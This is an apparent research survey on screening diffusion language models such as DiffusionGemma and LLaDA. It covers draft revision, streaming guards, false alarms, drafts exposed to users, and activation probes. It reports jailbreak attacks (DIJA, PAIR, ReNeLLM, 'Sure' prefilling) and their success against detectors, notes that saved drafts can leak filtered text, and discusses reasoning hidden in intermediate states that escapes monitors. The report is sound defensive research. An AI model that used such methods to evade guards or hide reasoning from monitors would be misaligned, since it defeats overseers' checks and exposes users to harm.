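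Two texts could therefore count as the draft. One is the block, which mixes accepted tokens with random ones. The other is the list of most probable tokens, which has a plausible word at every position much earlier. The final text comes from this list, so it can include tokens that the sampler never accepted. A mean entropy of 0.005 over 256 positions is a total of 1.28, nearly 13 times the acceptance budget, so the decoder can stop while some positions would still fail step 4. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* found that this happened at 0.4% of DiffusionGemma's positions, or about one per block. If the model's predictions are still uncertain after the maximum of 48 steps, the decoder outputs the most probable tokens anyway.

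The number of steps a block takes to become final depends on the text. In the DiffusionGemma Team's tests with reasoning switched on, the average was about 9 on school mathematics and 17 on competitive programming. Extracting data into a fixed format took two or three steps. A service therefore can't know in advance how long a block will take.

An example from DiffusionGemma's developers shows how much a draft can change. They asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, writing one token at a time, opened with −1, worked through the calculation, reached −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also gave −1 a high probability at first. Its answer changed to −15 at the next step, then to the correct −25 as the reasoning later in the block took shape. The whole answer took five steps, and the user would see only the final version.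 The developers chose this example to show the benefit of revision, so we can't use it to estimate how often a draft's meaning changes.

### Starting the next block early

The last part of a block is slow. When DiffusionGemma solved programming problems, the final 20% of a block took 22% of the steps and yielded only 10% of the tokens, according to *Blurring the Block Boundaries*. The paper's method, B3, uses those steps to start the next block as well, running both blocks through the network in the same pass. The next block can attend to the current one but not the reverse, so the current block's predictions don't change. B3 opens the next block once the entropy of every position in the current block has fallen below a limit, which it sets from the model's behaviour earlier in the same answer. With B3, DiffusionGemma ran 11.5% faster on average over ten benchmarks and lost 0.4 points of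 accuracy.

One Block Ahead, a method by Shen and colleagues, starts even earlier, working on two blocks in every pass from the beginning. When the current block is finished, the next one takes its place and keeps its tokens, the condensed predictions and its position in the sharpening schedule. The decoder resets only the record used for the stopping test, so the block can't stop because of results recorded while the text before it was still changing.

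They also worked out when this pays. Let α be the number of passes that a block saves for each pass it has already spent beside its predecessor, and r the cost of a double pass relative to a single one. The number of passes per block settles at the usual number divided by (1 + α), and speed changes by a factor of

(1 + α) ÷ r

On DiffusionGemma, α was 0.54 and r was 1.26, so a block that needs 12 passes alone would need about 8, each about a quarter slower. The formula predicts a 22% gain. Shen and colleagues measured 16.3%, perhaps partly because the first block of an answer has no head start. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Doubling the block to 512 tokens instead made the model 41% slower, so blocks much longer than 256 tokens are probably not worth using for this model on similar hardware.

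With both methods, a draft of the next block exists by the time the current one is finished, and finished blocks follow each other at shorter intervals. Blocks still become final from left to right, and text within a block becomes final no sooner. If the answer ends with the current block, the decoder discards the extra draft.

### How often accepted tokens change

*Blurring the Block Boundaries* measures revision most directly. For every position in a finished block, the researchers compared the first token the sampler accepted with the token in the final text. They used HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python programming problems.

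| Model and decoding | Tokens | Changed after first acceptance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, one block at a time | 237,496 | 633 | 0.27% |
| DiffusionGemma, accepted while drafting the next block early | 42,426 | 839 | 1.98% |
| LLaDA 2.1 mini, one block at a time | 51,520 | 1,441 | 2.80% |
| LLaDA 2.1 mini, accepted while drafting the next block early | 26,250 | 1,125 | 4.29% |

DiffusionGemma changes 0.27% of the tokens it has accepted, or about two tokens in every three full blocks. The rate is low because its sampler accepts a token only when the model is almost certain. LLaDA 2.1 accepts less certain tokens by design and changes about ten times as many. The rates rise when the decoder drafts the next block early, because the model is then continuing text that may still change.

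Tokens accepted on a block's first step are the least reliable. Shen and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma accepted 5.4% of a block's positions on that step, about 14 tokens, while the rest of the block was still noise. About 94% of these tokens stayed the same to the end. The other 6% come to slightly under one revised token per block, close to the total for HumanEval+. The two studies used different test sets, so the match is rough, but it suggests that much of the revision affects tokens accepted on the first step.

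An accepted position can lose its token and later get the same one back. This leaves no trace in the final text and doesn't count as a change in the table. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted at each step in 600 answers. They counted 4,524 withdrawals, meaning cases in which an accepted position lost its token, whether or not the same token came back. Only 220 of the answers had none. The median answer had two and the mean was 7.5, because a minority had many. Withdrawals are rare per token, but a filter that acted on acceptances would encounter them in most answers.

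None of these figures comes from harmful text. The HumanEval+ problems ask for code, and the DiffusionGemma answers averaged about 1,450 tokens, so much of the text was probably reasoning about the code. DiffusionGemma tends to need more steps for ordinary prose than for structured tasks such as code, and it may also revise prose more. The share of changed tokens also doesn't measure how often a guard's verdict would change. Changing a comma should leave the verdict the same, but changing "never" to "always" in a sentence about mixing two chemicals could reverse it.

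### The order in which positions fill

If final or nearly final tokens appeared strictly from left to right, a filter could treat a half-finished block much like autoregressive text. Asaria and colleagues measured the order with Kendall's τ, which compares the position of each pair of tokens with the order in which the sampler first accepted them. A value of 1 means strictly left to right, 0 means no relation, and −1 means right to left. (Their paper calls DiffusionGemma a masked model, but its noise is random tokens.)

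The average τ was between 0.43 and 0.60 on mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests. For answers in JSON, a rigid data format, it was −0.04, so position made almost no difference. On the longer tasks, the sampler accepted between 13 and 26 tokens at a time, often scattered over the block. The order was more regular at a coarser scale. When the researchers grouped the mathematics answers into stretches of four tokens and ranked the stretches, τ was 0.59, and with stretches of 64 it was 0.91. The left quarter of a block therefore tends to start filling before the right quarter, but the words within each quarter arrive out of order.

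*Blurring the Block Boundaries* found a stronger tendency for tokens to become final from left to right, with a median τ of 0.76 per block on HumanEval+ and 0.84 on a set of difficult science questions. Asaria and colleagues found 0.43 on almost the same programming problems, but they averaged over answers, and the later study's answers may have contained much more prose. Both studies found a left-to-right tendency, but its size remains uncertain.

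Filling positions in order also seems to help accuracy, at least in models that can't revise. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) compares two decoders on four such models, including LLaDA. The usual decoder keeps every prediction with a probability of at least 0.9, wherever it is in the block. If there is none, it falls back to the single most probable prediction. The other decoder accepts tokens only at the leftmost gap and in an unbroken run from there.

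With blocks of 128 or 256 tokens, the left-to-right decoders scored between 3 and 46 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Keeping one token per step instead of several changed the scores by no more than two points, so the damage came from the order rather than the parallelism. Much of it occurred because the model often gave its highest probability to an end-of-answer marker far to the right. The fallback kept that marker, and the rest of the answer had to fit in the space before it. In one test, LLaDA's score fell from 77.7% with 32-token blocks to 13.2% with a single block of 256. Allowing the end marker only at the leftmost gap raised the score to 64.5%, and filling every position in order raised it to 79.3%.

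Makarov and colleagues tested whether the early tokens caused the failures. They took failed answers and found the first step at which each departed from a left-to-right decoding of the same problem. They then changed only that step and let the decoder continue. This repaired the answer more often than changing a similar earlier step did. Fallback choices made up 11–35% of all the tokens kept but started 61–72% of the failures that left-to-right decoding avoided.

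Decoding in order was only slightly slower. Across 34 combinations of model, task and block length, the decoder that filled only the leftmost gap produced at least 0.92 times as many tokens per pass as the usual decoder. Most positions become certain only when the leftmost gap is within a few tokens, so looking further ahead gains little. A masked model that is decoded this way and does not edit tokens it has already written produces final text from left to right, several tokens at a time. A streaming classifier could follow it as it would an autoregressive model.

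*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to get the same property. These Nvidia models can do speculative decoding without a helper model, because the same weights propose tokens by diffusion and then check them autoregressively. The eight-billion-parameter version produced six times as many tokens per pass as an autoregressive model of the same size.

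The accuracy result doesn't apply directly to DiffusionGemma, because DiffusionGemma can undo a bad early choice. Accepting its tokens in order wouldn't make them final either, because the sampler could still withdraw them at the next step.

### Which streaming assumptions still hold

The assumptions behind streaming classifiers fare quite differently on the two sides of a block boundary.

| Assumption | Inside an unfinished block | Between finished blocks |
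|---|---|---|
| The text will not change | Holds for kept tokens in LLaDA; fails in LLaDA 2.1 and DiffusionGemma | Holds, except with Multiple Block Editing |
| The guard reads each token once | Holds in LLaDA only up to the first gap; fails in the other two | Holds, with the same exception |
| Verdicts come in text order | Fails, unless the decoder fills only the leftmost gap and never revises | Holds, one block at a time |
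| What follows is still unwritten | Fails, because later positions already hold tokens or drafts | Holds, unless the decoder drafts the next block early |
| Stopping prevents the rest | A stop saves only the denoising steps that remain | Holds for all later blocks |

LLaDA never changes a token once it has kept it, but a left-to-right guard that reads each token only once must still wait at the first unfilled position, even if most of the block beyond it is final.

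An ordinary streaming classifier can work on DiffusionGemma's finished blocks, since its cache, running totals and stopping rule all remain valid from one block to the next. But it needs answers that span several blocks. The DiffusionGemma Team reports that, with reasoning switched off, the model's answers averaged 239 tokens on an instruction-following test and about 300 on school mathematics. Many answers this short end in the first or second block, so the classifier has at most one chance to stop them partway.

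## What happens when unfinished drafts are screened or shown?

DiffusionGemma goes through about a dozen drafts before it finishes a block. Running a text guard on every draft would allow about a dozen chances to stop a short answer instead of one. It would also mean screening far more text, including sentences that may never reach the user, and would raise more false alarms. Some services also send drafts to users, and a filter applied only to the finished text does not check those drafts.

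### The cost of reading every draft

Reading all twelve drafts of a block means 3,072 tokens instead of 256, and caching saves less of the difference than one might hope, because the guard has to recompute everything from the first changed token onward. If k tokens change at random positions in a block of n, the first of them falls on average at position

(n + 1) ÷ (k + 1)

If three tokens in a 256-token block change at random positions, the first change falls at about position 64 on average. A guard that caches the text before that point must still reprocess about 193 tokens to check three changed ones. DiffusionGemma tends to settle the left part of a block first, so the changes are probably further right than this estimate assumes, and the cache probably saves somewhat more.

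The saving from caching also depends on which draft the guard reads. If it reads the block itself, the random tokens at unaccepted positions change at every step, so the guard cannot reuse its cache from the first such position onward. A draft made of the most probable token at each position is better for a guard because it changes less and looks more like language.

Screening drafts takes less compute when the answer is short. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, it gave a probability of almost 100% to blank padding at every position beyond 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. A guard that skipped the padding would read about 600 tokens over twelve drafts.

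A guard that screens every draft has little time to do it. The DiffusionGemma Team measured 13.56 milliseconds per denoising step on one H100 serving a single request. To judge each draft before the next one replaces it, a guard must read up to 256 tokens in that time, or about 19,000 tokens per second. Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second on the same chip, so a guard that checks its output token by token has about 5 milliseconds per verdict but only one new token to read. If the guard can't keep up with the drafts, either the decoder waits or the verdict applies to a draft that has already been replaced. If the decoder doesn't wait, a guard that takes 40 milliseconds can read only every third draft, and each verdict arrives about three steps late.

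An operator can run the guard on fewer drafts. *SentGuard* (2026) calls the choice of when to run a guard its invocation schedule. For autoregressive text, SentGuard checks at the end of each sentence, as a compromise between checking every token and checking only the complete answer. Sentences in a diffusion block don't finish in order, so the nearest equivalent is a check every few steps. Three checks per block would mean reading 768 tokens. The detector in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) runs only once, after the first block, to avoid the overhead of repeated detection, even though it is a tiny probe that takes much less compute than a text guard.

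Screening drafts helps less than the number of extra checks suggests. The text can still change after a draft is screened, so the guard also has to check the finished block. Correctly stopping a block at step 4 of 12 saves eight steps, or about 108 milliseconds of computing, but this saving is rare because few blocks in ordinary traffic are harmful. If the service holds back unfinished text, screening drafts doesn't make the user any safer.

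Starting the final check early may help more. DiffusionGemma's stopping test needs two matching steps, so the final text normally exists one step before the decoder confirms it. A guard that started reading at that point would gain about 14 milliseconds. It would have no way to tell that the draft was final, but it could wait until the model's average uncertainty had nearly reached the stopping threshold. Some checks would still be wasted.

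### Twelve chances of a false alarm

Suppose that a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts each time it reads. Over twelve drafts, the share of harmless blocks that it flags at least once can be as high as 12 × 0.5% = 6%, if no block ever gets two false alarms. If every reading were an independent draw, the share would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹² ≈ 5.8%

An answer of three blocks gets 36 readings, so the same formula, which treats readings as independent, gives a 16.5% chance of at least one flag. If the guard instead flagged the same blocks at every reading, it would still flag only 0.5% of blocks.

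The real figure lies between these extremes, because successive drafts of a block share most of their text. A harmless passage about preventing overdoses contains the word "overdose" in nearly every draft, so a guard that flags it once will probably flag it again, and the repeated flags do no extra harm. Other false alarms come from unfinished text, such as a half-formed sentence or a stray word that the model drops at the next step. Each draft can trigger new false alarms of this kind, and they should be most common in the early drafts, which differ most from one another.

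A simple model shows how much this matters. Let a be the false alarm rate at each reading and c the chance that a guard that has wrongly flagged one draft also flags the next. The chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is then

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − a(1 − c) ÷ (1 − a))ⁿ⁻¹

The second column below uses this formula with a = 0.5% and n = 12. The other columns apply the same model to a guard that stops the answer only after flagging two or three drafts in a row. The values of c are invented, since measuring them would require running a guard on real drafts.

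| Chance that a false alarm repeats on the next draft | One flag is enough | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent readings) | 5.8% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The idea of waiting for agreement comes from Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard, which act only when two tokens in a row are flagged. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this debouncing. An operator could apply the same rule to neighbouring drafts. According to the table, it removes most of the fleeting false alarms but few of the persistent ones, so it largely undoes the increase in false alarms from repeated checks but doesn't fix a guard that misreads a topic. Each extra draft the rule requires delays a stop by about 14 milliseconds. The rule can also miss harm that first appears in the last draft, so the check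 on the finished block should act on a single flag.

The 0.5% figure is probably optimistic for drafts. Guards are trained on fluent text, and Li and colleagues' full-answer classifier raised many false alarms even on prefixes, which were grammatical, unlike many drafts.

Setting the threshold for the whole series of readings is safer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences that a monitor flags at any point, and sets the monitor's threshold using a calibration set. For drafts, an operator could run the guard on every draft of 1,000 harmless blocks, record each block's highest risk score, and set the threshold so that only five blocks exceed it. The false alarm rate is then about 0.5% per block, however strongly the readings are correlated, as long as later traffic resembles the calibration set. This threshold is higher than one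 set for a single reading, so it lets more harm through at each reading.

The same work also tests a sequential method, which keeps a running measure of the evidence for harm. The measure starts at 1 and is built so that, for safe text, the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. An operator who stops the answer at 200 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 0.5%, no matter how many times the guard checks the text. The experiments covered steps of mathematical reasoning and turns of a conversation, where each check includes new text. A new draft mostly repeats the last one, so the evidence may build up more slowly when the method is applied to drafts.

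### How readable a draft is

Screening drafts helps only if a guard can make sense of them. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the closely related question of whether people can read what DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next. The model passes on the tokens in the block, which people can read, and a vector for each position, which they can't read directly. Each vector is an average of the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. In principle, these averaged vectors could carry reasoning that never appears as text.

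Engels and colleagues quantify this worry as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a state people can interpret. At its maximum of 48 steps, DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if the vectors are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

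To find out which figure applies, the researchers restricted the vectors. At each position they kept the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. At most 33 tokens can have a probability above 3%, and usually far fewer do. The restricted model did as well as the original on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks, even when they kept only the eight most probable tokens. So a short list of candidate tokens holds nearly everything the model needs from one step to the next.

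They then compared those words with the finished text. They gave the model 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and let it write up to four blocks for each, always running all 48 steps. A candidate token passed if it matched the final token at its position or at one within ten places, or if it was similar in meaning to one of those tokens, defined as being among its 50 nearest neighbours in another Gemma model's vocabulary. Of the tokens with a probability above 3%, more than 85% passed even at the first steps. The lists of eight contained many more that failed, particularly at late steps, where the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are noise. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), the same team notes that the roughly 10% of early tokens that matched nothing may still be meaningful, for example as part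 of another possible wording.

The 85% figure is less reassuring for a filter than it sounds, because the researchers counted single tokens, while a filter has to judge the meaning of a whole passage. A comma counts as a match if there is a comma anywhere within ten places, and a draft can contain almost all the right words in the wrong order. In the ferry example, "train" would probably count as similar to "ferry", even though it makes the sentence false.

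The case studies show how an early draft can mislead. When asked for a function that checks for balanced brackets, the model predicted confidently that the description would contain the word "bracket" but not where, so it spread the word's probability over many neighbouring positions. A guard reading the most probable tokens might see the word several times in a row. When the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first, its predictions at step 3 were a mixture of two sentences. One had a two-digit answer, most probably 12, and the other had a one-digit answer, with every later word shifted one place to the left. At step 4 the draft gave 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in its reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In other cases an early wrong answer stayed because the words around it had already settled.

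Early drafts are poorly suited to screening by a guard model, and late drafts are nearly the same as the finished text. Any useful point for screening drafts would therefore be in the middle steps. Finding it would require running the guard on drafts from each step and comparing the results with its results on the final blocks.

### Harm that only the drafts contain

Drafts can contain intermediate steps that the final text leaves out, which is a reason to read them despite the drawbacks. In one case study, Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and replaced it with "Gold" once they had settled. Sometimes the 3 stayed in the final text.

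The same could happen when a user asks for a dangerous substance to appear under a harmless code name. The real name may appear in the drafts but not in the answer, which would give a guard that screens the drafts an advantage over one that screens the finished text. This extrapolates from a puzzle about digits, and it is unknown how often it happens with real requests.

A broader test suggests that the finished text is usually enough for monitoring. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can tell what a model did by reading the model's reasoning and answer. One kind of test adds a hint to an exam question and measures whether the monitor can detect that the hint changed the answer. Another uses problems that require a particular theorem and measures whether the monitor can find the theorem in the reasoning. Engels and colleagues ran an existing set of such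 tests on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, giving the monitor only the finished text. They found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4.

The comparison is narrower than that result suggests. It covers six of the twelve test sets, excluding five because at least one model barely reacted to the change in the prompt and one because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. Most of the answers also ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma reasons in order from one block to the next, like an autoregressive model. An answer that fits into one block might be harder to monitor. But DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter than Gemma 4's in every test, and earlier work found that shorter reasoning is harder to monitor, so the comparison may understate how well DiffusionGemma does for the length of its text. The tests also concern what a model was doing, not whether its text breaks a content policy.

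Engels and colleagues list monitoring with intermediate tokens as an open problem. They think it might make a diffusion model easier to monitor than an autoregressive one, but they warn that the monitor's prompts would become much longer and more expensive. With eight candidates at each of 256 positions over 12 steps, a monitor would read 24,576 tokens per block, 96 times as many as the finished text contains. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates of the final words would cut that number considerably.

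### Drafts on the user's screen

Screening drafts is optional if nobody outside the service sees them. But Inception lets Mercury's customers choose between refined blocks and drafts. According to Inception's *Streaming & Diffusion*, the customer's program appends each refined block to the text. With the "diffusing" option on, each chunk contains the full text in its current state, and the sample code for a web page replaces all the displayed text with each new chunk. Birnbaum announced the option in *Introducing the Inception API* and said the company does not charge for the noisy tokens.

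Drafts can reach users by other routes too. LiteLLM, software that gives programs a common interface to many companies' models, passes the "diffusing" option on to Inception. Hugging Face's documentation for DiffusionGemma describes a component that displays drafts as the model refines them. The component receives drafts and finished tokens through separate functions, so a developer can easily filter one and forget the other. But mistral.rs' *Block-diffusion models* explains that mistral.rs, a program for running open models, sends DiffusionGemma's output one finished block at a time, so its users don't see drafts.

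Most streaming services only add text. In OpenAI's *Streaming events*, each chunk of an answer carries a "delta", the new text since the last chunk, and an answer cut short by the content filter ends with a code giving that reason. But OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial answers are harder to evaluate, and the company's moderation scores arrive only after the whole answer. The documentation for its guardrails software also warns that with streaming switched on, "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger".

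When text is only added, the filter eventually checks everything the user saw, because any sentence that appeared on the screen is still in the answer when the filter gets to it. Even if this happens after the user has read the sentence, the service can still delete it, warn the user or record the incident.

When users can watch a model's drafts, they may see text that the model later overwrites. Suppose a user asks who was convicted in a local fraud case. One draft names the wrong person, and the model corrects the name two steps later. The finished answer is accurate and passes the filter, but the user's screen has already shown an accusation against an innocent person, and a log of finished answers doesn't include it.

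Showing drafts also lets through harmful text that stays in the final version. Block screening holds back only finished blocks, but in an overwriting mode the user receives a block's drafts while the model is still writing it. DiffusionGemma's last draft normally matches the final text, so a service that displayed it would give the user the whole block before the guard could start its normal check.

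The risk of showing unfinished drafts depends on who receives them. At DiffusionGemma's speed, each draft would last about 14 milliseconds, less than the time between refreshes on an ordinary 60-hertz screen, so a casual reader would see a flicker. Inception does not give the time between Mercury's drafts. However fast the drafts arrive, someone trying to extract forbidden text can save them all with a few lines of code that record every chunk, so a filter that removes the finished answer acts too late.

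The overwriting mode can also cause errors in filters built for appended text. Inception's *Create a chat completion* describes the streamed chunks as deltas, but the diffusing mode puts each complete draft in the same field. A filter that joined the deltas would read all the drafts as one long answer. A guard that counts flagged tokens, as the Streaming Content Monitor does, could then reach its limit of up to ten because it wrongly flagged one harmless word that appeared in a dozen drafts.

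Neither Inception's page on the two modes nor the announcement of the diffusing option mentions moderation. The company may screen drafts on its own servers without saying so, but customers can't rely on that. Inception's *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid harmful, threatening or defamatory uses. They also disclaim liability for errors in the model's output, and users access content at their own risk.

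A customer who wants to moderate Mercury's answers should therefore leave the diffusing option off or hold back every draft until a guard has passed it, which adds the overhead worked out above. A customer who wants only the animation can produce it safely on a web page by scrambling random letters into an answer that the guard has already approved.

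## Can the model's internal states reveal harm before the text is final?

A diffusion model computes many more activations before its text is final than an autoregressive model does, and a probe can classify them even while the text is unreadable. Several groups have built detectors that use these extra activations. The detectors can often recognise a harmful request before the model has chosen any token of the answer. It is much less certain that they can recognise a harmful answer, because two of the three main studies trained their detectors on labels that describe the prompt.

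### Activations for an unwritten answer

After reading a prompt, an autoregressive model has activations for the prompt's tokens and a prediction for the first token of the answer. The fiftieth token's position doesn't exist until the model has written the first 49, so probes such as PGuard and the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ get one new set of activations for each token the model writes.

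A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a row of blanks. Its first pass computes activations for every blank. These depend on the whole prompt, and the model uses them to predict a token for each position, so they should contain some information about the answer it is about to write. The model recomputes them all at each step as blanks are filled, so a block that takes 12 steps yields 12 times as many activations as the same text from an autoregressive model.

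The detectors below reduce this mass of numbers in the same way. They average the vectors over many positions and pass the result to a small classifier. In LLaDA's eight-billion-parameter models each vector has 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the averaged vector, w the list of weights, and σ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters.

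### Why the first steps matter

An early signal is useful only if the early steps have some bearing on how the answer turns out. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, tested this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct by forcing particular words into the start of its answers. They first used openly harmful requests, which the model normally refuses. Fixing the word "Sure" at the beginning raised the share of successful attacks by 76.9%. They then used jailbreak prompts and fixed the first word as "Sorry", which cut the share by 24.3%. (Both figures appear to be percentage points.)

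In a further test, they inserted "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a 64-step run. More attacks failed when they inserted it earlier. They call this denoising-path dependence. LLaDA never changes a token it has kept, so a word chosen at step 1 influences all 63 later steps.

This is a reason to look for early signals, but it doesn't show that a probe can find them, because the researchers inserted the words themselves and did not have to predict them. The effect may also be weaker in models that revise. DiffusionGemma can withdraw a bad early token but seldom does, so early words probably steer it too.

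The same paper gives some evidence that the activations contain information the chosen tokens don't show. When LLaDA processed jailbreak prompts, refusal words and compliance words both had high probabilities in layer 27, a late layer, at different positions in the same draft. By the output layer, the model was moving towards one or the other.

Li, Nie and colleagues use the activations in a check they call an audit. They run the model once on the bare harmful request and once on the full attack prompt, which wraps the request in a template. They average the activations in each case and measure how far apart the two averages point:

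SD = 1 − cos(h_request, h_full prompt)

A large value suggests that the template has pushed the model away from its normal reaction to the request. The system then blanks out part of the first block and regenerates it, forbidding the original tokens at those positions. DIJA, an attack that gives the model a template with blanks to fill in, succeeded against LLaDA 98.1% of the time without the audit and repair and 51.9% of the time with them.

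However, the audit needs the bare request, and a real attacker sends only the full prompt. The defense also did much worse in other groups' tests. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* reports that DIJA still succeeded against DiffuGuard on LLaDA 76.5% to 84.3% of the time, and a third group measured 94.3%. The gaps are too large to ignore, even though the test prompts and judges differed.

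### A verdict before the first token

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) built the earliest of the detectors. In *Beyond the Prompt*, they trained two linear classifiers on the last layer of a frozen model. The prompt classifier uses activations from a pass over the prompt alone. The answer classifier uses activations at 256 answer positions while they are all still blank.

The training set had only 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. None of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, so the jailbreak tests below measure how well the classifiers generalize to a kind of prompt they were not trained on. On held-out requests without jailbreaks, both classifiers were correct about 96% of the time.

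The answer classifier makes its prediction before the first denoising step, but it performed best when trained on activations from the first 16 of 128 steps. Classifiers trained on a single step often did much worse at other steps, so an operator who wanted to run one probe throughout denoising would have to train it on a mixture of steps.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. An attack succeeded if the detector let the prompt through and the model then gave a harmful answer. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite a request until it works, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside a story, a table or a piece of code.

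| Attack | No detector | Prompt classifier | Answer classifier | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| PAIR | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| ReNeLLM | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| DIJA | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of nine attacks | 63.3% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |

The classifier that reads the prompt and the one that reads the blank answer positions perform equally well on average, but they fail on different attacks. DIJA breaks up the prompt with blanks, which makes the prompt classifier less reliable, but the answer classifier still detects the harm in most cases. On PAIR attacks, the prompt classifier does better.

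The last column is the researchers' detector, ReFuse. It combines the two scores and refuses the request when the result reaches a threshold:

λ × p_prompt + (1 − λ) × p_answer ≥ τ

ReFuse's weight λ and threshold τ were chosen on held-out training data. A simpler rule, which refuses when either classifier raises a flag, did almost as well, with an average of 3.7%. Each attack had about 180 prompts, so the gap between the two rules is about seven answers in 1,600. ReFuse's main advantage over the simpler rule is fewer false alarms. On XSTest, the undefended model refused 12.2% of the harmless prompts, compared with 15.6% with ReFuse and 20.0% with the simpler rule. On ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, ReFuse refused 0.7%.

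Larger classifiers helped little. When Hazimeh and colleagues replaced the linear classifiers with a small transformer that processed each position separately, the average attack success rate fell from 3.3% to 3.0% at the same false-alarm rate on XSTest.

ReFuse adds one pass, over the prompt, to the 128 the model already runs. Its other pass, over the blank answer, is the model's first denoising step. DiffusionGemma already reads its prompt in a separate pass, so ReFuse might not add any there. When the detector refuses, the model skips almost all the work of generating the answer. A check on finished text can't save that work. The researchers also tested a version that avoids the extra pass by taking both scores from the first denoising step, but it let through 26.9% of DIJA attacks, three times as many as the original, and refused 11.1% of the harmless science questions.

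ReFuse did less well on Dream-7B, another masked model. It let through 87.2% of the ReNeLLM attacks, while a short safety reminder added to the prompt let through 8.9%. Averaged over all nine attacks, the two defences were nearly level, at 13.2% and 13.9%. The researchers also tested an attacker who could see ReFuse's score for each attempt and use it to rewrite the request. After nine rounds, this attacker had succeeded on 11.1% of the harmful goals. The researchers did not test an attacker with access to the classifiers' weights, who could probably do better.

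### Is that an output filter?

The activations at blank answer positions depend only on the prompt and the number of blanks, since nothing else has gone into the model yet. For a given prompt and number of blanks, the answer classifier therefore gives the same score to every answer the model might write. If the model would refuse nine times out of ten and comply once, the refusals and the compliant answer would all get the same score. The detector is in effect an input check that uses the model's activations.

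Hazimeh and colleagues' data fit this reading. They grouped the answer classifier's scores by what the model went on to do without a detector.

| Request and outcome | Number | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, model answers | 698 | 0.0000 | 0.02 |
| Harmless request, model refuses | 22 | 0.0079 | 0.26 |
| Harmful request, model refuses | 710 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Harmful request, model complies | 1,575 | 0.9984 | 0.81 |

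The researchers wanted to know whether the classifier simply detects that the model is about to refuse. It mostly doesn't, because harmful requests score high whether or not the model refuses. In the 710 cases in the third row, the model refused, which breaks no policy, but the classifier still gave most of them nearly the highest possible score. This is a drawback for an output filter, though it does little damage in practice because the user gets a refusal either way. A worse problem is that a tenth of the requests that led to harmful answers scored about 0.06 or less (last row).

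How much harm a prompt produces also depends on the decoding settings. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* found that the sampling method strongly affects safety, independently of what the model has learned. A score computed before the first step can't take later sampling choices into account. In Hazimeh and colleagues' tests, using LLaDA's usual rule of keeping the most probable tokens, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 0.6% of plain harmful requests when it had 64 tokens to write in and 43.3% when it had 512. The answer classifier, trained with 256 blanks, let through 11.7% at 512 tokens, compared with 1.7% at 256. ReFuse did better, at 3.3%, because it also uses the prompt classifier.

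All the models in these tests start from blanks. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, so its first activations would differ between runs of the same prompt. Averaging over 256 positions should remove much of this variation, but the classifier might still need training on many random starts.

### A verdict after the first block

The detector in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* runs later and uses the activations of tokens the model has already chosen. It is a single linear classifier of the kind described above. After the first block, it averages the activations of the block's kept tokens at one middle layer (layer 18 in LLaDA) and estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system blanks out the block and 80% of the prompt's tokens, and the model rewrites the block. During generation, the system also shifts the model's activations towards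 those associated with refusals, a technique called steering.

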